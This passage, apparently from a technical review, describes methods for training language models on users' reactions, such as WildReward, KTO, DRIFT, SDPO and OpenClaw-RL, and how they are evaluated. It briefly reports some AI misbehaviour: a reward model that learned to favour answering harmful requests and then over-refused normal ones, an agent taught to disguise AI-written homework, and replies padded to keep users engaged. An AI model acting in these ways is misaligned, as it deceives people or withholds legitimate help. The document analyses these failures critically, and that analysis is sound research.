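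The skill was also narrow. Before training, models completed a purchase on 19% of exam tasks, and after 14 days of learning from true outcomes they did so on 99%. The products they bought matched the requests about as well as before. Most of what they learned, and later lost, was to press the "Buy Now" button. Most conditions had only three to five runs, and the judges that triggered second attempts at failed purchases also gave their models extra training data, so the models differed in training data as well as in judge.

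All the users were simulated as well, and simulated users are more polite than real ones. Seshadri and colleagues found polite expressions in 39.2% of simulated users' messages and 19.9% of real people's. Zhou and colleagues found a wider gap, with 49.0% for GPT-4o playing the customer and 15.3% for real people. But real customers' bluntness only helps when they know something went wrong, and the 451 real participants mostly couldn't tell.

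### Deciding which reactions to use

Together, these results suggest an order of checks for a developer who wants to train on reactions.

1. **Could the user check the result?** A user can see whether a poem rhymes, and a programmer who has run the code knows whether it crashed. If the user couldn't check, approval shouldn't make the reply a training example, however sincere it is. A complaint may still be useful, especially if it makes a specific claim that someone can verify.

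2. **Is the reaction a clear verdict on the result?** "The import error's gone" is one, and "thanks for trying" isn't. When the answer is unclear, the developer should leave the example out. This costs data, and Kongsilp's fading lives are a reason to watch how much is left.

3. **How many failures get through?** A false accept is a reaction to a failed reply that the labeller reads as approval. The developer should choose the labeller's confidence threshold to keep these rare, and should count them against checked outcomes. Kongsilp's thresholds held false accepts to about 3%, but that figure compared the feedback sense with another model's reading of the same reactions. It couldn't reveal that the customers themselves were mistaken.

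The threshold also depends on the task. When Kongsilp retrained the second feedback sense without one type of task and then tested it on that type, false accepts ranged from 0.5% to 8.1%. Even if the false-accept rate stays the same, more of the accepted examples will be failures when more replies fail. Suppose a labeller accepts 3% of reactions to failed replies and 44% of reactions to good ones. If 40% of replies fail, about 4% of the accepted examples are failures, compared with about 21% if 80% of replies fail.

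4. **Can verified outcomes fill the gaps?** Software tests, database checks and expert reviews can supply examples where users can't judge. The developer should balance them across types of task, because of what happened to the telecom scores. Outcomes need interpretation too. When Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with real people, they attributed 62.2% of the failures to the user and only 24.5% to the agent alone, so a failed task doesn't always mean a bad reply.

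Some outcomes only become visible later. *RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting feedback after people have seen the simulated consequences of their decision, and argues on theoretical grounds that this generally brings the trained model closer to what they want. Kongsilp suggests watching for real consequences, such as a returned product or a cancelled booking. These signals are slow and aren't always available to developers, but they can correct an earlier reaction. If Priya's finance department sends back her claim because the hotel is missing, the developer can remove her "ok thanks" from the list of successes.

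## Turning reactions into training updates

After deciding which reactions to trust, a developer has to choose how to use them to train the model. Take Priya's "No, I meant the other file", which she wrote after the assistant answered €2,400 for the second time. The developer can give the assistant's answer a low score, or find or write a better one and train the model to prefer it. They can also give the model her correction, see which words of its original answer become less likely, and train on the change in probability.

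### Scoring the reply

WildReward, from Peng and colleagues, is a reward model trained on reactions instead of preference pairs. The researchers took conversations from WildChat and had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, sort each follow-up message into five levels of satisfaction. They dropped the middle level, for messages that showed nothing either way, and numbered the rest:

1. Explicit rejection
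2. Error correction
3. Positive engagement, such as a relevant follow-up question
4. Explicit satisfaction

This produced 186,000 examples, each made up of the conversation so far, the latest request, the reply and a number from 1 to 4.

To get enough positive examples, Peng and colleagues broadened what counted as positive. They included engagement, and they relabelled a neutral message as positive if it closely resembled a positive one within two turns of it. This rule had held for 90% of the 20 examples they tried it on. It added 12,310 positives, an increase of 29%, which implies about 55,000 in total. Explicit praise is so rare in WildChat that most of these must be follow-up questions. A "good" reply in this dataset is therefore usually one that kept the user on the subject, and some of those users probably still lacked something they needed.

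The researchers could have trained the model to predict the level as an ordinary number, but that would treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4. Ordinal regression assumes only that the levels come in order. The model answers three yes-or-no questions about each reply: is its level above 1, above 2 and above 3? The loss, which training tries to make small, is

L = −Σₖ [ 1(y > k) log P(y > k | x) + (1 − 1(y > k)) log(1 − P(y > k | x)) ], for k = 1, 2, 3

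Here x is the conversation, request and reply, y is the level, and 1(y > k) equals 1 if the level is above k and 0 if it isn't. For a reply that drew a correction, y is 2, so the right answers are yes, no and no. The loss shrinks as the model's three probabilities approach 1, 0 and 0. To score a new reply, the model adds up its answers:

R(x) = 1 + P(y > 1 | x) + P(y > 2 | x) + P(y > 3 | x)

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. The user's reaction isn't part of x, so the model learns to predict reactions from replies alone and can score replies that nobody has reacted to.

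Most reward-model benchmarks present a better and a worse reply and count how often the better one gets the higher score. The larger WildReward model, with eight billion parameters, beat every conventional reward model tested on two of seven measures, although some of them had 70 billion. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether length and style mislead a reward model, it scored 69.7%, against 62.8% for the best conventional model. On a test of picking correct answers, it led by 65.6% to 64.4%. It was behind on the other five, including RewardBench (86.0% against 95.1%) and a test of predicting which reply people prefer (62.5% against 64.6%), which is surprising because it was trained on users' reactions. Peng and colleagues suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that the model resists superficial polish because users complain about long, wrong answers.

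The labelling model found and corrected about 572 cases where users complained about a justified refusal, or 0.3% of the dataset. When the researchers retrained the four-billion-parameter model without this correction, its score on prompts where refusing was right fell from 90.4 to 28.5, because the unfair complaints had taught it to prefer answering harmful requests.

The correction made the model worse on normal prompts, where the helpful reply was the right choice. Its score on these prompts fell from 97.0 to 72.0, so it now picks a refusal over a good answer more than a quarter of the time. The correction is still worth making if the two kinds of prompt matter equally, since it raises the average of the two scores from 63 to 81. But a developer who copied this step and checked only the refusal score would miss the drop on normal prompts.

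In other experiments, reward models did better when the same number of examples came from ten times as many users. The gap between two scores was also a good guide to confidence. Keeping only comparisons with a gap above 0.2, about half of them, raised accuracy to 87%.

The researchers tested WildReward by using it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. During training, the model wrote eight replies to each of 20,000 prompts and was trained to prefer the reply WildReward scored highest to the one it scored lowest. Its average across six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model scored the replies. When the model wrote the replies before training, four per prompt, the average reached only 58.6. Most of the benefit seems to have come from scoring replies as the model learned, which requires a reward model because a log of old reactions doesn't cover new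 replies.

### Scoring without a reward model

A developer can also train on each labelled reply directly. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a good or bad label for each reply, with no second reply to compare it to. It starts from how much more likely the reply has become since training began:

h = β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here π is the policy, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, and β is a constant that controls how strongly training holds the policy to that copy. KTO then gives the reply a value:

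- σ(h − z) if the label is good
- σ(z − h) if the label is bad

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and z measures how far the policy has moved from the frozen copy overall. Training raises these values, so good replies become more likely relative to that overall shift and bad ones less likely. The developer can weight good and bad examples differently, which helps when complaints far outnumber praise. KTO suits reaction data because most reactions concern a single reply, but it treats every label as correct.

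*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) describes a method called ReSpect that labels each of the model's actions positive, neutral or negative after the conversation ends. The labeller reads everything that followed the action, so a repair at message twelve can count against message three. ReSpect also stores the probability the model gave each action at the time, and can repeat the cycle of conversation, labelling and training.

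Scoring reactions by keyword takes the least computation. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) gives −1 for words such as "incorrect" or "redo" and up to +1 for words such as "thanks" or "continue". The score shrinks if the new message has little in common with the previous one (a cosine similarity below 0.2), because the user may have changed the subject. The score adjusts a small set of numbers for each user and leaves the language model unchanged. These numbers influence which of that user's stored preferences the assistant receives before it replies.

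A bad reply may have nothing to do with which preferences the assistant retrieved, so Hao and colleagues also estimate how much the retrieval was to blame. When a user complains, 20% of the score counts if the system had retrieved a relevant preference, and 90% counts if it hadn't. Without this step, the users' numbers grew uncontrollably.

In 3,600 sessions with simulated users, the system completed 55.2% of tasks, compared with 54.4% for a rival that saved notes for its own use after each session, a difference that could be due to chance. The system also needed about 7% less typing from the user and ran out of turns slightly less often. Keyword scores may be good enough for choosing which preferences to show, where a mistake affects one user and later messages can undo it. Using them to change a shared model is much riskier because they count every "thanks" as approval.

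### Building a better reply from the complaint

The methods in this group all use direct preference optimisation (DPO), as Wu and colleagues did with Moshi. With y⁺ as the preferred reply and y⁻ as the rejected one, its loss is

L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

This is the Bradley–Terry model with the policy's own change in probability in place of a reward score. The loss flattens as it falls, so pairs the model already separates well have little further effect.

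A complaint supplies y⁻. The developer still needs y⁺, and the published methods differ mainly in where they get it.

| Method | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Check that the preferred reply is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildFeedback, GPT-4 version | GPT-4's new reply, guided by a summary of what the user wanted | The reply that drew the complaint | None |
| WildFeedback, on-policy version | The trained model's reply, guided by the same summary | The trained model's reply without the summary | GPT-4 compares them against the summary |
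| DRIFT | A fresh reply from the current model | The reply that drew the complaint | None |
| Meta, user-guided rewrites | The model's rewrite, guided by the follow-up | The model's original reply | A reward model must not score it lower |
| Meta, user-based rewards | The highest-scoring of 64 replies | The lowest-scoring of 64 replies | The reward model's score |

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) started with 148,715 multi-turn WildChat conversations. GPT-4 identified messages that met any of nine criteria for satisfaction or nine for dissatisfaction. It agreed with human experts fairly well on satisfaction (kappa 0.69) but less well on dissatisfaction (0.50), the more important label here. GPT-4 then summarised what each user seemed to want, such as "concise and direct answers", and wrote a new reply using that summary as an instruction. The researchers also told it to keep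 the reply safe, since some users wanted harmful content. This produced 20,281 preference pairs.

In the on-policy version, the small model being trained wrote both replies, one with the summary and one without. The advantage is that the model might really give either reply, but small models follow such summaries less reliably. GPT-4 compared samples of the pairs using the user's preferences as a checklist. It favoured the reply meant to be better over 70% of the time when GPT-4 had written the pair, but only about half the time when a small model had. The researchers discarded the small models' failed pairs, which removed around half the data, but kept all of GPT-4's pairs.

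Training on these pairs helped, but most of the gain may come from having GPT-4 write the replies. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares replies with those of a reference model, the length-adjusted win rate of Microsoft's small Phi 3 rose from 24.3% to 34.9%. Shi and colleagues also trained it on GPT-4 replies to 20,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a standard dataset with no user reactions, and it reached 32.5%. For Qwen 2, the UltraFeedback version did slightly better (40.6% against 39.4%). The benefit of user feedback was clearer when Qwen 2 wrote its own pairs (42.6% against 38.3%). This comparison is useful for judging such systems because a strong model's rewrites can improve a weak model regardless of what the users said.

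*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does not use a stronger model. They first warm the model up on 491 pairs in which a user complained about one reply and was satisfied with the revision. Priya's conversation would supply such a pair. They then keep each reply that drew a complaint as the rejected one, have the current model write a new reply, and label it preferred without checking it. After each round of training, the improved model writes the preferred replies for the next.

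Two rounds of training with about 11,000 complaints raised the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, a test built from difficult requests by real users, and the 14-billion version from 55.1 to 58.3. Raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by about nine points for both. But the trained models wrote longer replies, about a fifth longer for the larger model on WildBench, and adjusting AlpacaEval for length cuts the gains to 3.0 points for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger. The 491 warm-up pairs account for all but 0.7 points of the smaller model's adjusted gain, and the larger model's adjusted score was slightly higher after the warm-up than at the end. The WildBench gains came almost entirely from the rounds after the warm-up.

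The content of users' complaints seems to have mattered little. Normally the model is given the complaint when it writes the preferred reply. When the researchers left it out, the smaller model scored 51.0 on WildBench instead of 51.7. They take this as evidence that the benefit comes from using real failures as the rejected replies.

Another possible explanation is that training mostly taught the model to write less like an old ChatGPT, since the rejected replies came from older ChatGPT models and the preferred ones from Qwen2.5. Wang, Li and colleagues' own results give this some support. They ran the same procedure on UltraFeedback, keeping its rejected replies and replacing the preferred ones with fresh replies, and the larger model gained more (from 55.1 to 59.3) without any user complaints. Running DRIFT on ChatGPT replies that nobody had complained about would help separate the two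 explanations, but the paper doesn't include that test.

The mathematical argument for DRIFT shows that a small training step improves the model on average if the fresh reply is better than the rejected one often enough, and if favouring it moves the model in a useful direction. These conditions are reasonable when the rejected reply comes from a weaker model, but they become doubtful when a company trains on complaints about its current model, because the fresh reply may repeat the same mistake. For example, if Priya's assistant answered her again without her correction, it could well return to the budget.

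The reverse arrangement did much worse. The researchers adapted an existing method, SPIN, to train the model to favor ChatGPT replies that had satisfied users over its own. After two rounds, the smaller model's WildBench score had fallen from 48.7 to 37.9. Praised replies in old logs make poor examples to imitate because a reply that pleased someone in 2023 can be worse than what a newer model would write.

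Meta's method, from Jin and colleagues, has two versions. When a follow-up contains feedback, the model rewrites its earlier reply to address it, and the rewrite becomes the preferred reply. When there is no feedback, the model writes 64 replies and a reward model picks the best and worst. Both versions use a "persona", a short summary of what the user has seemed to like across past conversations. The DPO formula includes the persona alongside the prompt, so the model learns, for example, to prefer numbers and statistics only for users who want them.

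The rewrites are based on feedback about replies that aren't in the data. Jin and colleagues didn't want to train on ChatGPT's replies, so they kept only the users' messages and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write new replies in between. A user who asked for more detail was reacting to ChatGPT's reply, and Llama's may already have had plenty. The reward-model check should remove some of the resulting bad rewrites. A company using its own logs wouldn't have this problem.

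The best-known result, a 77.9% length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, comes from the version that picks from 64 replies. That version depends on an existing reward model, so its result provides little evidence about learning from complaints. The rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. For that experiment, the researchers simulated users who pointed to a faulty step in a maths solution without giving the answer ("Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error"). Human annotators had already marked the faulty steps, so the simulated users were much more reliable than real ones.

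### Learning from what the correction says

Self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), described in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, is based on the observation that a model can often fix a reply once it has seen the user's objection. SDPO trains the model to give the improved reply before the user objects. This training requires neither a score nor a second reply.

It works on one reply at a time:

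1. The model writes a reply y to the conversation x, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.
2. The user sends the next message, o.
3. The developer adds o to the original prompt, marked as a future message that should guide the answer. The same model with this extra information is the hindsight policy, π(y | x, o).
4. The hindsight policy doesn't write anything. It only assigns a probability to each token of the reply that the model has already written.
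5. Training compares the two probabilities for each token and shifts the model towards the hindsight policy.

The comparison for token i is the log-ratio

Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ]

where y₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the reply before that token. If the objection makes a token less likely, Aᵢ is negative and training makes the token rarer in that context. If it makes the token more likely, Aᵢ is positive and training reinforces it.

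The user who objected "I said YES or NO only" to the reply "YES, water is wet" wanted the answer without the explanation. In an example with invented probabilities, the original model gives "YES" a probability of 0.7 and the hindsight policy gives it 0.8, so its log-ratio is log(0.8 / 0.7), or about +0.13. The comma that begins the explanation falls from 0.6 to 0.05, so its log-ratio is log(0.05 / 0.6), or about −2.5. Training therefore barely changes the answer and strongly discourages the explanation.

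The same update can be written as a distillation loss. Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. Here the teacher is the hindsight policy:

L = Σᵢ KL( π(· | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ‖ π(· | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) )

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. Each update changes the student and leaves the teacher fixed. Suppose that after "YES" the model had two options, a comma with probability 0.6 and ending the reply with probability 0.4, and that with hindsight these become 0.05 and 0.95. The divergence is 0.6 × log(0.6 / 0.05) + 0.4 × log(0.4 / 0.95), or about 1.14. Reducing it moves probability from the comma to the end of the reply. The researchers used the log-ratio of the tokens actually written instead, because it gives the same update on average and is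 simpler to compute.

The table gives four models' benchmark scores before and after training on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 WildFeedback conversations. IFEval tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, Arena-Hard contains difficult requests, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, maths and coding | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
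| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Qwen3-4B's score on maths and coding fell from 9.0 to 7.8, the only clear regression. The same model had the largest gain, on AlpacaEval 2.0. The researchers suggest that smaller models are worse at working out what a follow-up implies about their reply. Many of the other changes are under a point and could be noise.

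These gains depended partly on filtering. WildFeedback is the small part of WildChat that GPT-4 had selected for containing feedback. On a random sample of WildChat of the same size, Qwen3-8B gained about half as much on AlpacaEval 2.0 and IFEval, and its maths and coding score fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Real conversations were also harder to learn from because ChatGPT had written the replies, while the method in its pure form is designed for the model's own. The method still worked far better than imitation on these conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to copy the same ChatGPT replies halved its AlpacaEval score to 18.9.

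SDPO can also adapt a model to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges. When the researchers reversed the user's tastes after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new ones. One Qwen3-8B model played both the user and the judge, so this shows that the trained model quickly learned a style Qwen3-8B can recognise. Real users will be less consistent than the simulated one.

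### Does the log-ratio measure what the user wants?

The SDPO paper gives a mathematical reason to think the log-ratio tracks a hidden reward, r(x, y), which represents how much the user values a reply. The argument depends on two idealised assumptions.

The first is about the user. Each possible next message o has some ordinary probability, p(o | x), and some value to the user after that reply, r(x, y, o). The user picks messages in proportion to both:

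p(o | x, y) = p(o | x) × e^r(x, y, o) / Z(x, y)

Z(x, y) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The second assumption is that the model uses the message as perfect evidence, following Bayes' rule:

π(y | x, o) / π(y | x) = p(o | x, y) / p(o | x)

In words, a reply becomes more likely in hindsight to the extent that it would have made this reaction more likely. Putting the two together gives

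log [ π(y | x, o) / π(y | x) ] = r(x, y, o) − log Z(x, y)

If a reply's hidden reward is its average value over all the messages the user might send next, then the average log-ratio equals r(x, y) − log Z(x, y).

Neither assumption is close to true. People say "ok thanks" out of habit, and language models don't apply Bayes' rule exactly. The researchers describe the model as stylised. Even if both assumptions held, the argument would have gaps. The result holds on average over the messages a user might have sent, but training uses only the one they sent. Z also depends on the reply, so a higher log-ratio doesn't necessarily mean a higher reward.

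An extreme case illustrates the second gap. Suppose one reply is worth 5 to the user and another is worth 1, whatever the user says next. Log Z is then also 5 for the first reply and 1 for the second, so both log-ratios are zero and the method can't distinguish the excellent reply from the poor one. Under these assumptions, the average log-ratio measures how much a reply changes what the user says next, which can be as large for a poor reply as for an excellent one. The benchmark results are a better reason to take SDPO seriously than this proof is.

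### Combining scores with corrections

Many reactions show approval or disapproval without explaining it, so a method that learns only from explanations can't use them. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that learns from reactions with and without explanations. It trains the model behind OpenClaw, a personal agent that does tasks on the user's computer, while people use the agent.

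After each reaction, a judge model votes several times on the previous reply, with +1 for good, −1 for bad and 0 for unclear, and the majority becomes the score. The judge also decides whether the reaction contains a usable correction. If the user wrote "you should have checked the file first", the judge turns this into a short hint. The same model with the hint in its prompt then acts as the teacher, much as in SDPO. A bare "thanks, looks good" produces a score and no hint. The total loss is simply

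L = L_score + L_hint

Hints can cause trouble if they pull the teacher too far from what the model would normally write, so the researchers generate several and choose the one for which the teacher's most likely tokens overlap most with the model's own. They also cap the log-ratio (at ±1 for personal agents), so the comma's −2.5 would count as −1. In a separate test on tool use, half of the replies were too long to finish without a cap, compared with a fifth with one.

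The main experiment used three simulated users. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted feedback of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted warm comments such as "well done!" None of them mentioned these preferences in their opening message. Wang, Chen and colleagues counted how many sessions it took before the model's first reply suited the user three times in a row.

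When one model served all three users, the combined method needed about 10 sessions on average, compared with 14 for scores alone and 30 for hints alone. Two systems that stored notes about users without training the model needed about 15. When each user had a separate model, the combined method also needed 15, so it had no real advantage over keeping notes. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the combined method took about 12 sessions with well-chosen hints. With random hints it took 16, which was no better than using scores alone.

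The experiment measures how fast a model picks up surface habits, not whether it grades homework better. A model could satisfy the teaching assistant by padding. The student's preference is also an awkward example of successful learning, since many schools wouldn't want an assistant that learns to disguise its work.

### Choosing between the routes

| | Scoring the reply | Preferring a better reply | SDPO |
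|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions it can use | Any with a clear verdict | Mostly complaints and corrections | Any next message, though most carry little information |
| Where the blame falls | The whole reply | Whatever differs between the two replies | Individual tokens |
| Who interprets the reaction | A separate labeller | A separate labeller, and often a model that writes the new reply | The model being trained |
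| An irrelevant follow-up | Dropped if the labeller recognises it | Dropped if the labeller recognises it | Usually has almost no effect |

Scoring replies with a reward model is least affected by sparse feedback. Only about one follow-up in five contains clear feedback, but a reward model trained on that fifth can score replies to any prompt, including those in the many conversations that end after one reply. SDPO can't learn from those conversations because the user leaves without a follow-up. Meta's 64-reply version, like WildReward, avoids this problem by using a reward model.

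SDPO does best at assigning credit to the right words, but it can also single out words that weren't the mistake. If Priya's correction makes "€2,400" less likely, training will lower the probability of that number, although the mistake was to open the budget at all. SDPO also uses only the next message, so a repair that arrives several turns later will count against the wrong reply. ReSpect handles late repairs better because its labeller reads the rest of the conversation. With preference pairs, credit depends on how similar the two replies are. A light rewrite isolates the change the user asked for, while a fresh reply from another model also differs in tone, length and other ways, and DPO will train on all those differences.

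SDPO has no separate labeller, so the model being trained has to interpret users' reactions itself. If training makes the model worse, it may also get worse at reading feedback. Kongsilp's models got worse when they judged their own work, but they had to give verdicts, while a model trained with SDPO only has to react to the user's words. SDPO's longest published personalisation run covers 1,500 exchanges with simulated users, which is too short to rule the problem out. An outside labeller stays the same during training, and the developer can measure its errors.

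Irrelevant follow-ups are a good test of these systems. In an SDPO experiment, the model drafted an email and the follow-up "What is 27*4?" gave log-ratios close to zero throughout. Some other changes of subject gave slightly positive ones, so the method can mildly reward a reply just because the user moved on. A labeller that recognises the change of subject will discard the example, and OpenClaw-RL's judge can vote 0. But a labeller that mistakes it for a complaint creates a preference pair that the loss weights at full strength, despite the weak evidence. Leaving out doubtful cases is therefore more important for methods that use scores or preference pairs than for SDPO.

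Developers also disagree about whether the content of negative feedback adds much beyond the fact that it is negative, and the results for DRIFT and SDPO support different answers. Content clearly matters more when the correction is wrong. Suppose the assistant correctly says the Titanic sank in 1912 and the user insists on 1911. A scoring method wrongly marks down the reply but doesn't specify what should replace it. A rewrite guided by the correction puts 1911 into the preferred reply. SDPO makes "1912" less likely, and the effect is stronger the better the model is at following corrections. A developer can safely learn from "I said YES or NO only", because the user decides what format they want, but a correction about a fact needs checking before it is used in either kind of training.

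## Testing whether the trained model is better

Researchers disagree about whether learning from the content of users' feedback improves a model, and part of the disagreement is about how to measure improvement. Liu and colleagues found that training on this content mostly helped with short questions and hurt with long ones. In September 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied that the feedback does help, but automatic judges don't detect the improvement.

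### Rewriting replies with and without feedback

Liu and colleagues took 1,000 replies each from LMSYS and WildChat that had drawn negative feedback. GPT-4o-mini then answered each request twice, first from the request alone and then with the old reply and the user's complaint included. A reward model scored both answers.

Given only the original request, the reward model scored the feedback-informed answer higher in 19% of the LMSYS cases and 9% of the WildChat cases. When it was also given the complaint, these figures rose to 48% and 44%, which still shows no advantage for the feedback-informed answers. Most of their initial deficit therefore came from scoring them against a request that left out what the user later asked for.

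The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the model that was given the feedback was also given the old reply. That reply usually came from a much weaker model, and the new answer may have copied its structure or mistakes. When answers were judged on the request alone, GPT-4o-mini's fresh answers beat the old replies 86% of the time on LMSYS and 90% on WildChat, while its feedback-informed answers beat them only 61% and 46% of the time.

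Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned two models with seven billion parameters, Vicuna and Mistral, on about 20,000 rewritten answers of each kind. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 two-part questions averaging 92 tokens, and on 500 WildBench questions averaging 499 tokens. GPT-4 scored the answers, and higher scores are better on both tests.

| Model and source of complaints | MT-Bench, trained without feedback | MT-Bench, trained with feedback | WildBench, trained without feedback | WildBench, trained with feedback |
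|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Feedback helped in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons and hurt in all four on WildBench. Learning from the feedback left Vicuna below its starting WildBench score of 26.0. Its score also fell when the researchers used only whether users were pleased or displeased, applying KTO to praised and criticised replies. That method scored 21.3 with LMSYS data and 24.3 with WildChat data.

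Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that targeted fixes may help with easy tasks but not with hard ones. The second is that WildBench requests tend to spell out what the user wants, and a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow such requests less closely. For example, someone who specifies every detail of a chart doesn't want the extra labels that another user once asked for. The second explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. A mismatch between training and test material is a less likely cause, since WildBench draws on the same source as WildChat and the largest drop came from training on WildChat. The weak old replies could also have contributed, if the rewrites kept their faults and the models learned them.

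### Checking whether a known problem was fixed

Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the faulty reply to the model in both conditions, so that only the feedback differed. To be sure the replies were faulty, they had Gemini 3 Flash introduce errors, one at a time, into answers that OpenAI's o3 had given to 500 difficult requests. It reversed a cause and effect, removed a crucial detail, swapped a name or inverted the logic. In one example, a database command that deleted inactive users became a command that deleted all users. Human reviewers checked 64 of the altered answers and confirmed that 92% were now wrong.

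Two models then revised the 2,000 altered answers. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the error 86% of the time without feedback and 96% of the time with it. Feedback raised the rate for the much smaller Qwen3-8B from under half to about 80%.

Qwen3-8B revised answers more successfully when the feedback was more informative. In the published tables, it fixed 49% of the errors with no feedback, 60% when a simulated user said only that the answer was wrong, 66% when the user identified the problem, and 81% when the user explained the fix.

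The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 cases of feedback from real conversations. Feedback raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. Yet when Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions of each answer, it chose the one written without feedback more often, by 55% to 33% for Gemini 3 Flash and 52% to 35% for Qwen3-8B.

That preference could be reasonable if both revisions had fixed the problem, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at cases where only the feedback-informed revision had fixed it. The judge still chose that revision in only 34% of 215 cases for the larger model and 54% of 274 for the smaller one.

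The judge can recognise these errors when nothing else differs. It preferred o3's original answers to the altered versions at least 96% of the time. It is less reliable when two answers differ in many ways at once. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, and the judge seems to have favoured the more polished style.

Models also seem to be worse at judging corrections they couldn't have made themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of answers written by Qwen3-8B, it picked the corrected answer 88% of the time for errors it could fix alone, but 72% of the time for errors it had needed feedback to fix. A developer who uses similar models to write and judge answers is therefore most likely to miss the improvements that only users could have supplied.

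### How much the reply settles

The results from real conversations are weaker than they look. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged which issues were resolved, with the user's feedback visible. "Resolved" therefore roughly means that the revision did what the user asked, which favors revisions written for that purpose. The judge couldn't see the feedback when comparing pairs, so some of its apparent mistakes may have been sensible rejections of answers that followed a bad suggestion.

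People agreed well with the resolution labels on the altered answers (kappa 0.81) but poorly on the real conversations (0.24), and the 34% and 54% figures depend on the labels for the real conversations. The researchers left out about half of the feedback because it seemed too personal to apply to other users. No person checked which revision was better overall, and the answers were so long and varied that the annotators couldn't rule out new errors in the revisions.

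The altered answers provide firmer evidence because the error is known. When only one revision fixed the error, the judge chose it 55% of the time for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one. An automatic judge can therefore overlook a real fix, so the low win rates in Liu and colleagues' comparison don't prove that feedback is useless. *RefineBench* (2025), which scores answers to 1,000 problems against checklists, found that most models improved little over five rounds of revising on their own but a lot when given feedback.

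Don-Yehiya and colleagues only tested models that could see the feedback, so their results don't explain the WildBench scores. They expect the benefit to carry over to training but don't show that it does. A trained model has to answer a new request from a different user, who hasn't given any feedback yet.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Its method, SLIFT, splits each feedback message into separate points and sorts them before training. If every good answer to the request would have to satisfy a point, SLIFT trains it into the model's default behaviour. If a point is only one reasonable preference, SLIFT uses it to train a second component, which reads the finished draft and decides whether to suggest a change. SLIFT ignores the remaining points, which made up about 38% of those in real feedback.

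Training on 15,000 real examples raised a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model's score from 65.9% to 69.7% on IFEval and from 63.8% to 66.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Its knowledge score on MMLU-Pro didn't change. SDPO, which doesn't sort feedback, also raised scores on IFEval and AlpacaEval 2.0. The IFEval result matters most because that test uses fixed rules to check whether responses follow instructions, so an AI judge's bias toward polished writing can't explain the improvement.

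Training preferences into the default behaviour as well gave an IFEval score of only 67.6%. This partly supports the idea that a model follows requests less closely when it treats one user's preference as everyone's. But about two thirds of SLIFT's IFEval gain came from the second component, which gives the model another chance to improve its answer, so a fairer baseline would let the original model revise its answers too.

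Simulated users make a test too easy because they give more usable feedback than real users do. In SLIFT's data, an AI annotator rated the first piece of feedback as fully usable (relevant, specific, and clear about what was wrong and what to change) in 97.0% of simulated tasks but 50.4% of real ones.

### What a live test can show

In a randomised comparison, or A/B test, a developer randomly assigns users to the old model or the new one. Both groups then contain about the same mix of experts, polite people and difficult requests, and any outside event affects them equally. If the groups differ by more than chance would produce, the new model caused the difference. Comparing this month's thanks with last month's can't show that the model caused a change, because the users and their requests may have changed too.

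However, randomisation doesn't make the developer's measure good. If a model trained to keep users talking gets longer conversations, the test shows that the training worked, but not that the replies improved. An assistant that ended every reply with "Would you like a breakdown?" might get another message from Priya and still miss her hotel bill.

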